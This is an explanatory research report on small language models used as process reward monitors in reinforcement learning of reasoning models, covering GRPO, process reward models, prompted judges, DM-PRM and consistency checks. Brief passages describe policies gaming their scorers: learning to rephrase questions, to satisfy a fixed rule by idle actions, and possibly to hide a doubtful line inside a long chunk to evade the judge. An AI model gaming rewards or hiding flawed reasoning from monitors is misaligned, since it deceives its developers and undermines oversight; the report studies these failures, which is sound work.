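# Using small language models as process reward monitors during reinforcement learning of reasoning models

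## What is a process monitor, and why use a small model for it?

A process monitor is a small general-purpose language model that scores the written reasoning of another language model while that model is being trained. The model being trained is a reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate work, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program rates each attempt, and an update makes the highly rated attempts more likely. The rating usually depends only on the final answer. A process monitor adds a second rating, either of the individual steps or of whether the reasoning is consistent, so in principle it can distinguish good reasoning from a lucky result. Researchers don't yet know whether a model small enough to run alongside training can do this reliably, and much of the evidence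 comes from larger or specially trained judges.

A model is asked how many pencils Mara has left if she buys 4 boxes of 12 and gives away 10. It writes "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 10 = 38. Answer: 38." The answer is right, but both steps are wrong. 4 × 12 is 48 and 46 − 10 is 36, so the two errors cancel. An outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, is 1, as it would be for a faultless solution. A process reward depends on the intermediate reasoning, so it can be 0 for each step if the scorer detects the errors.

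*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models reach correct answers through wrong steps. Human raters checked correctly answered problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and "trace error" was the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. Among 70-billion-parameter models that learned from final-answer correctness, with no human-written solutions beyond five examples in the prompt, the best trace error was 12.4%. The best process-based method had 3.8%. That comparison overstates the benefit of process rewards, because the 3.8% model had first learned to imitate human solutions. A model trained only to imitate them had a trace error of 3.5% when a process reward model chose among 96 sampled solutions, without any reinforcement learning. The raters also disagreed a good deal.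 The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must object to a step and 22.8% if one is enough. These results show that models do reach right answers through wrong steps, but not how much a process reward during training reduces the problem.

### From a reward to an update

The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout. Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* simplifies the training update to a product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to make an output more likely. The second is a number for how good that output was. The update makes the output more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

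When answers can be checked, that number can be based on an automatic test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes such a reward. For a maths problem, the policy must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can compare it with the answer key. For a programming problem, a compiler and a set of test cases check the code. Responses that keep their reasoning inside marked tags also earn a format reward of equal weight. In this version of the training, the reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning.

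A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the problem was, so training algorithms compare it with a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of rollouts of the same problem, scores each one, subtracts the group mean and divides by the group standard deviation:

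A_i = (r_i − mean) / sd

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the pencil problem.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with a monitor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working, answer 38 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Two cancelling slips, answer 38 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
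| Wrong answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 |

With the outcome reward alone, the flawed rollout gets the same push as the clean one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, points out that GRPO in this form also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. So the update makes "4 × 12 = 46" more likely along with everything else in the solution. The right-hand columns assume that a monitor has caught the slips and halved the reward. The flawed rollout is still pushed upwards, because two others in its group did worse, but only a fifth as strongly as the clean one. The halving is arbitrary; real systems combine the two rewards in several ways, and some give each step its own advantage.

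GRPO compares rewards within a group, so a monitor that adds the same amount to every rollout's reward has no effect. Errors that differ between rollouts cause harm, and dividing by the standard deviation can make small errors large. If all four rollouts in a group reach the right answer, the outcome reward favours none of them. But if a monitor scores three of them at 1.00 and the fourth at 0.98, for whatever reason, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73.

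### Verifier, reward model, judge, monitor

Researchers use these words loosely, and findings about one kind of checker often turn up as evidence about another.

An outcome verifier checks only the final answer. Usually it is a fixed rule of the kind DeepSeek used. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such rules give clear pass-or-fail results, but need a known answer and give feedback only at the end of a solution. Some outcome verifiers are neural networks called outcome reward models, which learn from graded solutions to predict whether a whole new solution is correct.

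A trained process reward model, or trained PRM, is a language model fine-tuned on solutions in which each step has a label. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) built one that gives a probability of correctness after every step and scores the solution by multiplying these probabilities. If the two pencil lines got 0.1 and 0.2, the solution would score 0.02. Labels mean different things for different PRMs, so two PRMs can disagree about the same step even if both have learned their labels well. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people judged whether each step was correct and reasonable. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a model write eight continuations from each step and labelled the step good if at least one reached the right answer. By that rule, "4 × 12 = 46" passes if a single continuation happens to make the compensating slip.

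A prompted general-purpose judge has had no fine-tuning for the job. It is an ordinary language model with frozen parameters, and the developer writes an instruction that tells it what to check. The instructions vary a great deal:

- In *CAPO* (2025), an off-the-shelf model reads a whole rollout and lists the numbers of the wrong steps.
- A judge in *ExpRL* (2026) rates single steps from 1 to 5, with a reference solution in front of it.
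- *Think with Extra-Image* (2026), on a model that outlines farmland in images, uses a 32-billion-parameter judge to check whether the reasoning addresses the question, agrees with the answer and hangs together; the verdict becomes a yes-or-no reward.
- Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, uses judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but asks them only whether the final answer is correct.

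Only the last of these is known to use small judges throughout, and it does not score steps. The line between prompted judges and trained PRMs is also blurred because some trained PRMs write a critique first and then derive a score from it, much as a prompted judge might. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these PRMs generative. They differ from prompted judges in their training.

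Other monitors only flag problems. They read the chain of thought, typically for signs of misbehaviour rather than bad arithmetic, and alert a person or block an action, but their output does not affect the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on AI safety, warns that process supervision, which shapes the reasoning directly, might make the written reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. The same small model with the same prompt could flag problems or supply a reward, depending only on where its output goes.

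In this report, a "process monitor" is a small, general-purpose language model that is prompted to act as a judge and whose scores form part of the reward. We compare it with outcome verifiers, trained process reward models (PRMs), and monitors that flag problems but don't affect the reward.

### The case for a small judge

"Small" means roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. This range is a convention based on absolute size rather than size relative to the policy. Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge counts as small, even though it is about fifteen times as large as the smaller of the two policies it scored. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy from before training as the judge, which avoids the need for a stronger outside model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a 27-billion-parameter judge to score a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, so its judge falls outside the definition.

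The main argument for using a small model is that it takes less compute, since a judge that supplies rewards has to score every rollout. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained only on rule-based rewards, gives an idea of the scale. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek used no judge in that run, but scoring each rollout once would have taken 5.3 million calls, and scoring each reasoning step separately would have taken 53 million, assuming ten steps per solution. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula: prompts times rollouts per prompt times steps per rollout. Its own scorer measures how probable the known answer becomes after each step instead of using a judge, but the formula holds for any method that evaluates steps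 one at a time.

Judging each step in a separate call adds work because the model must also read all the earlier steps. For ten steps of equal length, the ten calls involve reading 55 steps' worth of text instead of 10, unless the software stores the earlier computation.

Some designs reduce the computation needed for judging. Lightman and colleagues' trained PRM scores every step in one pass over the solution. The judge in *CAPO* also covers all steps in one reply, but the method collects several critiques of each rollout and takes a vote, which multiplies the work. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that compares whole completions in pairs. Sixteen completions make 120 possible pairs, but the developers arranged them in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16 calls. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language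 Models* (2026), a reward model that returns one number in a single pass needs considerably less computation than the policy uses to write its answer token by token. A judge that writes out a critique loses much of that saving.

The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 1.5-billion-parameter judge needs about a twentieth of the computation that a 32-billion-parameter one does to read the same text. The judge also has to fit in memory. GRPO was attractive because it removed PPO's second network, and a judge as large as the policy puts a network of that size back, even if a frozen network needs fewer resources than one in training. Prompting the judge also requires no step labels and no retraining. DeepSeek gave the resources needed for retraining as one of its reasons for avoiding neural reward models.

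Using a small judge can also make experimental results easier to interpret. When a 27-billion-parameter judge improves a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the gain may come from the stronger model teaching the weaker one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* acknowledges that it cannot rule this out. That explanation is much less plausible when the judge is no more capable than the policy. Whether such a judge still helps matters in practice to developers of the most capable models, because they have no stronger model to use.

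However, a weak judge may reward solutions that only look right. In one of Wang's runs, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.82 out of 1 to a fluent solution whose last line adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

### How prompted judges came back

Process supervision began with human labels. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, with 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model (PRM) picked correct solutions out of many candidates better than an outcome reward model did, but they did not train a policy against it. Human labels on that scale are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* replaced them with automatic labels derived from continuations of partial solutions. Using its trained 7-billion-parameter PRM as a step reward in PPO raised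 Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% using an outcome reward model. In 2025, outcome-only training raised R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which made process supervision look unnecessary. *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without achieving the intended goal, as a reason for leaving out neural reward models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that DeepSeek's developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Both problems remain, but prompted judges returned within months, with *CAPO* in August 2025 and several more systems in 2026. Better off-the-shelf models may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues report that a model's skill as a prompted judge is closely related to its own reasoning ability, which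 puts small judges at a disadvantage.

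## How does a small general-purpose model turn a reasoning step into a score?

Software splits the chain of thought into steps, gives the small model a prompt containing a step, its context and a question about the step, and converts the model's output into a number. What the number means depends on how each of these stages is designed, so two monitors built on the same model can reward quite different behaviour.

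### Cutting the reasoning into steps

The simplest rule starts a new step at every blank line, or at labels such as "Step 1" if the policy writes them. But blank lines follow a solution's layout more than its logic. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution by a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which the rule separates the phrase "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces. The first piece gives a judge nothing to check, and the second contains an equation with no stated purpose.

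Their alternative is to teach the policy to mark its own steps with tags. A 70-billion-parameter model first divided correct solutions into chunks under written rules. Each chunk had to serve one purpose and form an unbroken argument, and a new chunk began when the work entered a new phase. The researchers kept only divisions that reproduced the original text exactly, and fine-tuned the policy on them. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then wrote 6.0 steps per solution, compared with 9.6 under the blank-line rule, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems barely changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after). On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a judge of the same size scored 36.1 when trained with chunks and 32.4 when trained with blank lines. That gain appeared only when the judge was trained by reinforcement learning; with ordinary fine-tuning,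 the two rules worked about equally well. The comparison did not include a judge that was only prompted.

Segmentation matters more for models that reason at length. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines divides the output of most current open models of this kind into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each, but they lacked the resources to try their own method on such models. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, judging each step in a separate call would require about 800 million judgements at 150 steps per rollout. Letting the policy mark its own chunks would reduce that number, but it would also give the policy some control over what the judge scores. During training, the policy could learn to hide a doubtful line in a long, otherwise sound chunk.

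### What goes into the prompt

The judge needs at least the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, because a step such as "so x = 7" can't be judged by itself. The *StepWiser* prompt contains these three parts and an instruction to check the new step for explicit errors. It also includes a note that a step without calculations is acceptable, presumably to keep the judge from rejecting steps that contain only planning or explanation.

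Developers can also include a reference solution in the prompt, which makes the judge's task closer to comparison than to checking. Including the later steps or the final result makes it easier for the judge to find the step that went wrong, but also makes it more likely to approve every step in a successful rollout. Results from a judge given any of this extra information don't carry over to a judge without it.

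### Reading a score from two logits

Suppose the prompt ends with "Is this step correct? Answer Yes or No." Before a language model writes a token, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The developer can read the logits of Yes and No and stop there, without letting the judge write anything. If Yes has a logit of 2.0 and No has 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the sigmoid function converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

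score = 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82

This score is the probability of Yes if the judge must answer either Yes or No. If the judge's most likely response actually began with "The step…", Yes and No may both have been improbable, and the score then compares two very small probabilities. A developer can detect this by checking the combined probability of the two words.

Even a clean 0.82 does not mean that the step has an 82% chance of being correct. *Jev-IDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, defines calibration as agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and cautions that a model's output does not have this property automatically. To calibrate the judge, a developer takes steps with known labels and fits two numbers, a and b, in

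score = sigmoid(a × difference + b)

The example above used a = 1 and b = 0. For a judge that approves too readily, the fit might give a = 0.5 and b = −0.25, which lowers the same step from 0.82 to 0.62. Fitting these two numbers still requires some labels, though far fewer than training a PRM.

The fit may also fail on new text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. A threshold set on English text to meet a 95% target met it in only 8 of 51 locales. Those were classification tasks, not reasoning steps, but a policy's writing also changes during training, so a calibration fitted at the start could be inaccurate by the end. A system that accepts every step scoring above 0.5 depends heavily on calibration. One that compares steps with each other depends on it less, because when *a* is positive, calibration changes the distance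 between two steps' scores but never their order.

### Letting the judge write a critique first

When the score comes from two logits, the judge writes no analysis, so it has to detect a faulty multiplication in the same forward pass in which it reads the step. The judge can instead write an analysis and then a verdict. In the *StepWiser* template, it states the goal of the chunk, checks the chunk's logic and calculations, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative", which a program converts to 1 or 0. For a finer score, a developer can sample several critiques and use the share of positive verdicts.

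Xiong and colleagues trained judges to either write a critique or give a verdict directly, using the same reinforcement learning with labels for every step. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.5 on ProcessBench with a critique and 47.9 without one. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were 36.2 and 34.3. The researchers' explanation is that a critique draws on the model's existing reasoning ability, and a weak model has less of it. If the same holds for judges that are only prompted, the smallest monitors would gain little from writing critiques.

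Writing a critique also takes more compute than scoring a step in a single pass. At 200 tokens per critique, the 53 million step judgements in the R1-Zero estimate would require over 10 billion tokens. The *StepWiser* judge could write up to 3,096 tokens about each chunk, while the chunks themselves averaged about 120. Taking a majority vote over eight critiques required eight times as much writing and improved the 7-billion-parameter judges by only 1.3 to 2.2 points.

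The formats also fail differently. A critique may end without a readable verdict, or identify an error and still approve the step. Yes-or-no verdicts also produce ties, and if every step in a group is "Positive", the monitor adds no information. Two logits always yield a number and seldom tie, but they don't show why a step scored badly. Both formats can be too lenient. When Xiong and colleagues stopped balancing good and bad steps in the training data, their 7-billion-parameter judge approved most steps, and its score dropped from 60.5 to 47.9. In a logit score, the number b can correct a general lean towards Yes. Written verdicts allow no such adjustment unless the developer samples many of them.

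Such verdicts can improve solutions. In one test, a policy wrote solutions in chunks and retried any chunk the judge rejected, up to five times. Average accuracy on two sets of maths problems rose from 31.2% to 36.9% with 1.5-billion-parameter models and from 57.4% to 63.3% with 7-billion-parameter ones. In another test, fine-tuning on solutions chosen using the judge gave 63.0% accuracy, compared with 60.9% when solutions were chosen by final answer alone. Neither test trained a policy by reinforcement learning against the judge's scores, so neither shows how reliable the judge would be during such training.

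### Correct, valid or useful?

A judge asked "Is this step good?" could check at least three things: whether the step is correct, whether it follows from the steps before it, or whether it makes a right final answer more likely. The pencil problem, whose answer is 38, shows how these checks can give different verdicts. Suppose a model starts with a 70% chance of solving it. The chances below are invented for illustration, and the last two rows are alternative continuations of "4 × 12 = 46".

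| Step | Is the statement true? | Does it follow? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 4 boxes of 12, and 10 pencils go." | Yes | Yes | 70% | 0 |
| "4 × 12 = 46" | No | No | 10% | −60 |
| "46 − 10 = 36" | Yes | Yes | 5% | −5 |
| "46 − 10 = 38" | No | No | 95% | +85 |

The first row is faultless and useless. It repeats the question and leaves the work where it was. The third is sound arithmetic on an inherited error, so a judge that asks only whether the step follows will pass it. (Monitors that check consistency rely on questions of this sort.)

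Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step score should be the last column. Their reasoning starts from the purpose of training, which they take to be more right final answers. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to discovering a solution, and a score for correctness would discourage some of that exploration. They define progress as the change in the probability of success:

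progress = P(success after the step) − P(success before the step)

Subtracting the chance of success before a step keeps the step from getting credit for a position that was already good. *Math-Shepherd* and similar methods label a step only by the chance of success after it. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% and another raises it from 30% to 50%. A score based only on the chance afterward ranks the first step higher, although it did harm. In the pencil problem, the same kind of score gives the restatement 0.7, although it makes no progress. When the researchers rewarded a policy with a strong model's chance of success after each step, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

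Estimating this probability requires a model to attempt the rest of the problem, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. If the prover is the policy itself, the added term produces the same update as the outcome reward alone. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any position, even after a bad step, and a very weak one fails from every position, so with either one every step scores near zero. Useful provers are in between, and they can be weaker than the policy. In reinforcement learning with 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both. Progress rewards made the policies more than 7 percentage points more accurate than outcome rewards did, and the smaller policy needed about a sixth as much training to match its outcome-only counterpart. In those runs, a trained verifier predicted the prover's progress. These results support measuring progress,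 but they don't show that a small model can estimate it from a prompt.

The last row of the table shows the problem with this argument. The second slip gets the largest progress score because it leads back to the right answer. That may be acceptable if the aim is more right answers. But if the developer wants to stop policies from reaching right answers through wrong steps, the score rewards what they are trying to prevent, and the question put to the model has to be about correctness.

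In practice the distinction is not always clear. Xiong and colleagues also trained judges on a measure of relative progress. They sampled 16 continuations from each point and labelled a step good if the success rate after it was more than 0.7 or 0.8 times the rate before, depending on the model. This label penalises steps that lower the success rate enough, but a step that only restates the question leaves the rate unchanged and passes. Replacing the *Math-Shepherd* rule with this label raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's ProcessBench score from 53.8 to 60.5, but the 1.5-billion-parameter judge's only from 36.1 to 36.2. Sampling the continuations with the larger model took about 14 days on eight data-centre GPUs. A prompted monitor avoids this sampling because it judges progress without measuring success rates.

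### DM-PRM: one question per step

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests DM-PRM, the clearest case of scoring steps without step labels or fine-tuning the scorer. The policy was small, at 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct), but the scorer, Jev 1.13, cannot be counted as small. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that answers set questions with probabilities and writes no text. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of such systems, TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data and describes it as "neither small nor an LLM".

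The tasks also differed from mathematics problems. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the policy has up to 50 turns to complete a chore such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description, chooses the options and buys it. Each turn counts as one step, so there is no need to decide where steps begin.

After each episode, the scorer received the task, the first observation and a log of every action with the environment's response. For each step, it answered whether the step made progress toward completing the task. The ALFWorld prompt defined progress to include actions such as opening a place not yet searched or picking up an object the task needs, and to exclude actions such as repeating an earlier move. Before any training, on a mixture of expert and random play, the average score was 0.92 for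 picking up an object named in the task and 0.07 for picking up any other object.

The method then standardises these probabilities the way GRPO standardises rewards, but uses the mean and standard deviation of all steps in all rollouts of the same task. If the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.20, a step with 0.85 gets a credit of +3.5 and a step with 0.05 gets −0.5. The method multiplies each credit by a weight and adds it to the advantage of that step's tokens. When standardising, it never divides by less than 0.1, so tiny differences stay small. With this minimum, the rollout that got an advantage of −1.73 for scoring 0.98 against three scores of 1.00 would get only −0.15.

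These credits exist even when every rollout in a task group fails and the outcome reward does not distinguish between the rollouts. In the first round of training, this happened in 9 of 16 task groups in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop. In the nine failed ALFWorld groups, moves that reached somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the steps in the top tenth by credit.

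Fan and colleagues added the credit to GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO. The last two already derive step-level signals by comparing rollouts that pass through the same situation. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the policy completed the task.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
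| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 | 93.6 | 75.9 |

The environment decides whether an episode succeeded, so these gains reflect better task performance rather than just higher ratings from the scorer. The gains over GRPO are large and appeared in all three ALFWorld runs. On WebShop, the gains over the other two methods are smaller than the spread between runs. Most WebShop test goals also occurred in training, but on those that did not, adding the scorer still raised GRPO's result from 69.2% to 77.0%, based on one run with it and one without. Scoring cost less than $20 in fees per ALFWorld run and took under 2% of the training time.

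A control experiment shows that the content of the scores mattered. The researchers replaced the scorer with a fixed rule that gave 0 to invalid, repeated or ineffective actions and 1 to everything else. By the 60th round, the policy trained with the rule completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, against 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the scorer. The rule-trained policy had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are very large.

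Even when the scores are sensible, training on them can make a policy worse. An untrained policy in WebShop mostly buys the wrong product, so purchases had an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches. When a pilot run compared all steps with each other, purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 episodes within three rounds, because the policy was learning to browse. Comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches, and reducing the weight from 1 to 0.3, solved the problem. The WebShop results in the table depend on this fix. A developer can spot the problem before training by checking whether the kinds of action that finish a task score below average.

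The scorer also had information that a monitor may lack, because the last line of every log recorded whether the episode had succeeded. The WebShop prompt included an instruction to use this information. Fan and colleagues answer that on ALFWorld the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%, which is reassuring for that benchmark. On WebShop, however, they show a pair of rollouts in which opening the chosen product and buying it scored above 0.9 in the successful rollout and below 0.1 in the failed one. Those scores may well be right, but knowledge of the outcome could account for much of the difference, and none of the ablations removes the outcome from the log.

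### From household chores to mathematics

DM-PRM did not score the policy's reasoning. Its scorer read a log of actions and environment responses, which left out the thoughts the policy wrote before each action. The credit still applied to every token in the turn, including those thoughts, so poor reasoning that led to a useful action earned the same credit as good reasoning. Outcome rewards have the same weakness, but over a whole trajectory rather than a single turn.

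The same procedure can be applied to mathematics. A developer can get a probability from the logits of any open model that can answer Yes or No, then standardise those probabilities within a group of maths rollouts, even if every answer in the group is wrong. The check on average scores should also apply. If a policy usually gets its final answers wrong, lines that commit to an answer will score low and lines that set up the problem will score high, so the policy may learn to keep setting up the problem. But comparing steps of the same kind is harder in mathematics, because a line of algebra doesn't come with a label such as "search" or "purchase".

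The accuracy of the scores is much less likely to carry over. ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens" after a useless action, and the log shows which places the policy has already searched, so the judge can do much of its work by reading. No such message follows an error like "4 × 12 = 46", so the judge has to do the multiplication. Jev may be particularly unsuited to this, because TypeSafe's own documentation rules out counting and arithmetic, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). The prompt's penalty for repetition would also need rethinking, since solvers often find mistakes by going back over earlier lines. Fan and colleagues tested one scorer, one policy and two environments, so their results don't show whether a model of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters could replace Jev, even in the household tasks.

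## How can a monitor check consistency without knowing the right answer?

A monitor can compare one piece of text with another and look for contradictions. If a policy writes "48 − 10 = 38" and then answers 36, the monitor can reject the rollout without solving the problem, because the two numbers differ. But it would have to multiply to reject "4 × 12 = 46". A model too weak to solve a problem might therefore still detect that a solution contradicts itself, which makes checking consistency an attractive task for a small monitor.

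Researchers have checked reasoning for consistency by comparing it with the policy's final answer, other rollouts of the same problem, or source texts such as news articles. Many of these comparisons are a form of natural language inference, a standard task in which a model reads two passages and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Small models can do this well on short sentences, but they are less reliable on real chains of thought. Most systems that train on consistency also use the right answer in the reward.

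### Checking the answer against the reasoning

A policy can reason its way to one answer and then give another. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and videos. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each chain of thought and judged whether the final answer agreed with it. After the model was fine-tuned on worked examples, its reasoning and answer agreed in 85.2% of cases on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, and 82.3% on MMVU, a set of questions about specialist videos. After GRPO with an outcome reward, agreement fell to 81.3% and 79.7%. Human experts who checked 50 cases from each set also found a drop, but of only three cases on MathVista and two on MMVU.

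In most of these contradictions, sound reasoning leads to a wrong answer. This happened in 18.4% of a related 7-billion-parameter model's outputs on MMVU, while only 2.5% had flawed reasoning followed by a right answer. An outcome reward penalises the sound reasoning along with the wrong answer, so a consistency check here would mainly protect that reasoning from the penalty.

Huang and colleagues' training method, ACRE, does not use GPT-4o-mini. It shuffles the answer options, shows the policy its own reasoning again and asks for a second answer. If the reasoning supports a particular option, the policy should choose that option wherever it appears in the list. The 7-billion-parameter policy is therefore its own judge. It only has to write a short answer, so in one comparison training took 5.6 GPU-hours instead of 4.5. ACRE adds a bonus to the usual outcome reward:

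| The policy's two answers | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1.0 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.9 |
| The same wrong answer twice | 0.3 |
| Two different wrong answers | 0 |

Calculating the bonus requires the right answer, and the bonus rewards correctness more than consistency. A rollout with a right first answer gains only 0.1 if the second answer matches it. The bonus matters more when the first answer is wrong. The rollout then gets 0.9 if the same reasoning leads to the right option on the second attempt, but 0.3 if the policy repeats its mistake. This partly offsets the penalty that sound reasoning would otherwise receive.

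Compared with GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two visual maths benchmarks. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, which the researchers had also used to compare bonus sizes. Agreement between reasoning and answer rose to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, slightly above the levels before GRPO. GPT-4o-mini judged this agreement, but its verdicts were not part of the reward, so the increase did not come from training the policy to satisfy that judge.

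Whether GRPO makes a policy less consistent depends on the test. On MMVU, the share of answers that stayed the same after the options were shuffled rose from 31.4% to 49.8% with plain GRPO, and to 74.6% with ACRE. The fine-tuned model often ended its reasoning with a letter, as in "thus the answer is (C)", and after shuffling that letter refers to a different option. A policy can therefore do better on the shuffling test by naming the option's content instead of its letter, even if its reasoning is no better.

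### Checking a step against other rollouts

GRPO already samples several rollouts of each problem, so a monitor can compare them without generating more. If seven rollouts contain "4 × 12 = 48" and one contains "4 × 12 = 46", the outlier is probably wrong. But this works only if the policy usually gets the step right.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested that condition on a 4-billion-parameter model. A 235-billion-parameter model found the step where each failed solution went wrong. If that step contained a factual or mathematical error, the large model rewrote it as a separate question for the small model to answer. The small model answered correctly in about two-thirds of all failed solutions. In those cases it had the knowledge but had made a slip, the kind of error that other rollouts can expose.

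SSC-GRPO compares each step with the reasoning in the seven other rollouts of its group. The policy, which has 4 or 8 billion parameters, is again its own judge. It answers each comparison with one word, "entailment" (+1), "neutral" (0) or "contradiction" (−1). The method multiplies each score by 0.8 if the other rollout reached the right answer and by 0.2 if it did not, then adds up the weighted scores. Because of this weighting, the check also relies on the answer key.

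Suppose a group of four rollouts contains one clean solution to the pencil problem, one with two slips that cancel out, and two that get 48 but then subtract incorrectly. The step "4 × 12 = 46" contradicts the other three rollouts, so it scores −0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −1.2. In the clean solution, "4 × 12 = 48" agrees with two rollouts but contradicts the one with the cancelling slips, so it scores −0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.4. The rollout with the cancelling slips has the full weight of 0.8 because its final answer is right, so a lucky solution can lower the score of a correct step in another rollout.

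Hu and colleagues also tested the judges by checking 210 comparisons by the 4-billion-parameter base model and 553 by the instruction-tuned version against GPT-4.1's verdicts. They ran a second test on SNLI, a set of everyday sentence pairs with human labels. Precision here is the share of the judge's "contradiction" verdicts that match the reference, which is GPT-4.1's verdict in the first test and the human label in the second.

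| Judge | Text compared | Overall agreement | Precision of "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | Rollouts | 75% | 71% |
| 4B instruction-tuned | Rollouts | 85% | 76% |
| 4B base | Everyday sentences | 55% | 95% |
| 4B instruction-tuned | Everyday sentences | 91% | 97% |

When the judges reported a contradiction between everyday sentences, they were nearly always right. On rollouts, about a quarter of the contradictions they reported were false alarms by GPT-4.1's standard, although their "entailment" verdicts were at least 95% precise. Reasoning may be harder to compare because two solutions can approach the same problem differently. If one uses x for a price and the other uses it for a quantity, "x = 7" and "x = 12" don't conflict.

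Hu and colleagues argue that these judges are good enough because most of their mistakes are "neutral" verdicts, which add nothing to the score. That is a fair defence when the judge misses a contradiction. But a false contradiction lowers the score of a step that may be sound, and the monitor uses contradictions to locate errors. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, and the comparisons used only 20 questions per model.

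Training with SSC-GRPO still gave better results than GRPO alone. The average over seven benchmarks of maths and factual accuracy rose from 43.8 to 47.3 for the 4-billion-parameter base model, from 64.3 to 66.0 for the instruction-tuned version, and from 43.3 to 45.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. About two-thirds of the base model's gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where its score rose from 8 to 13 problems out of 30. Its average gain on the other six benchmarks was about 1.3 points. The checking also made each training step take more than 40% longer.

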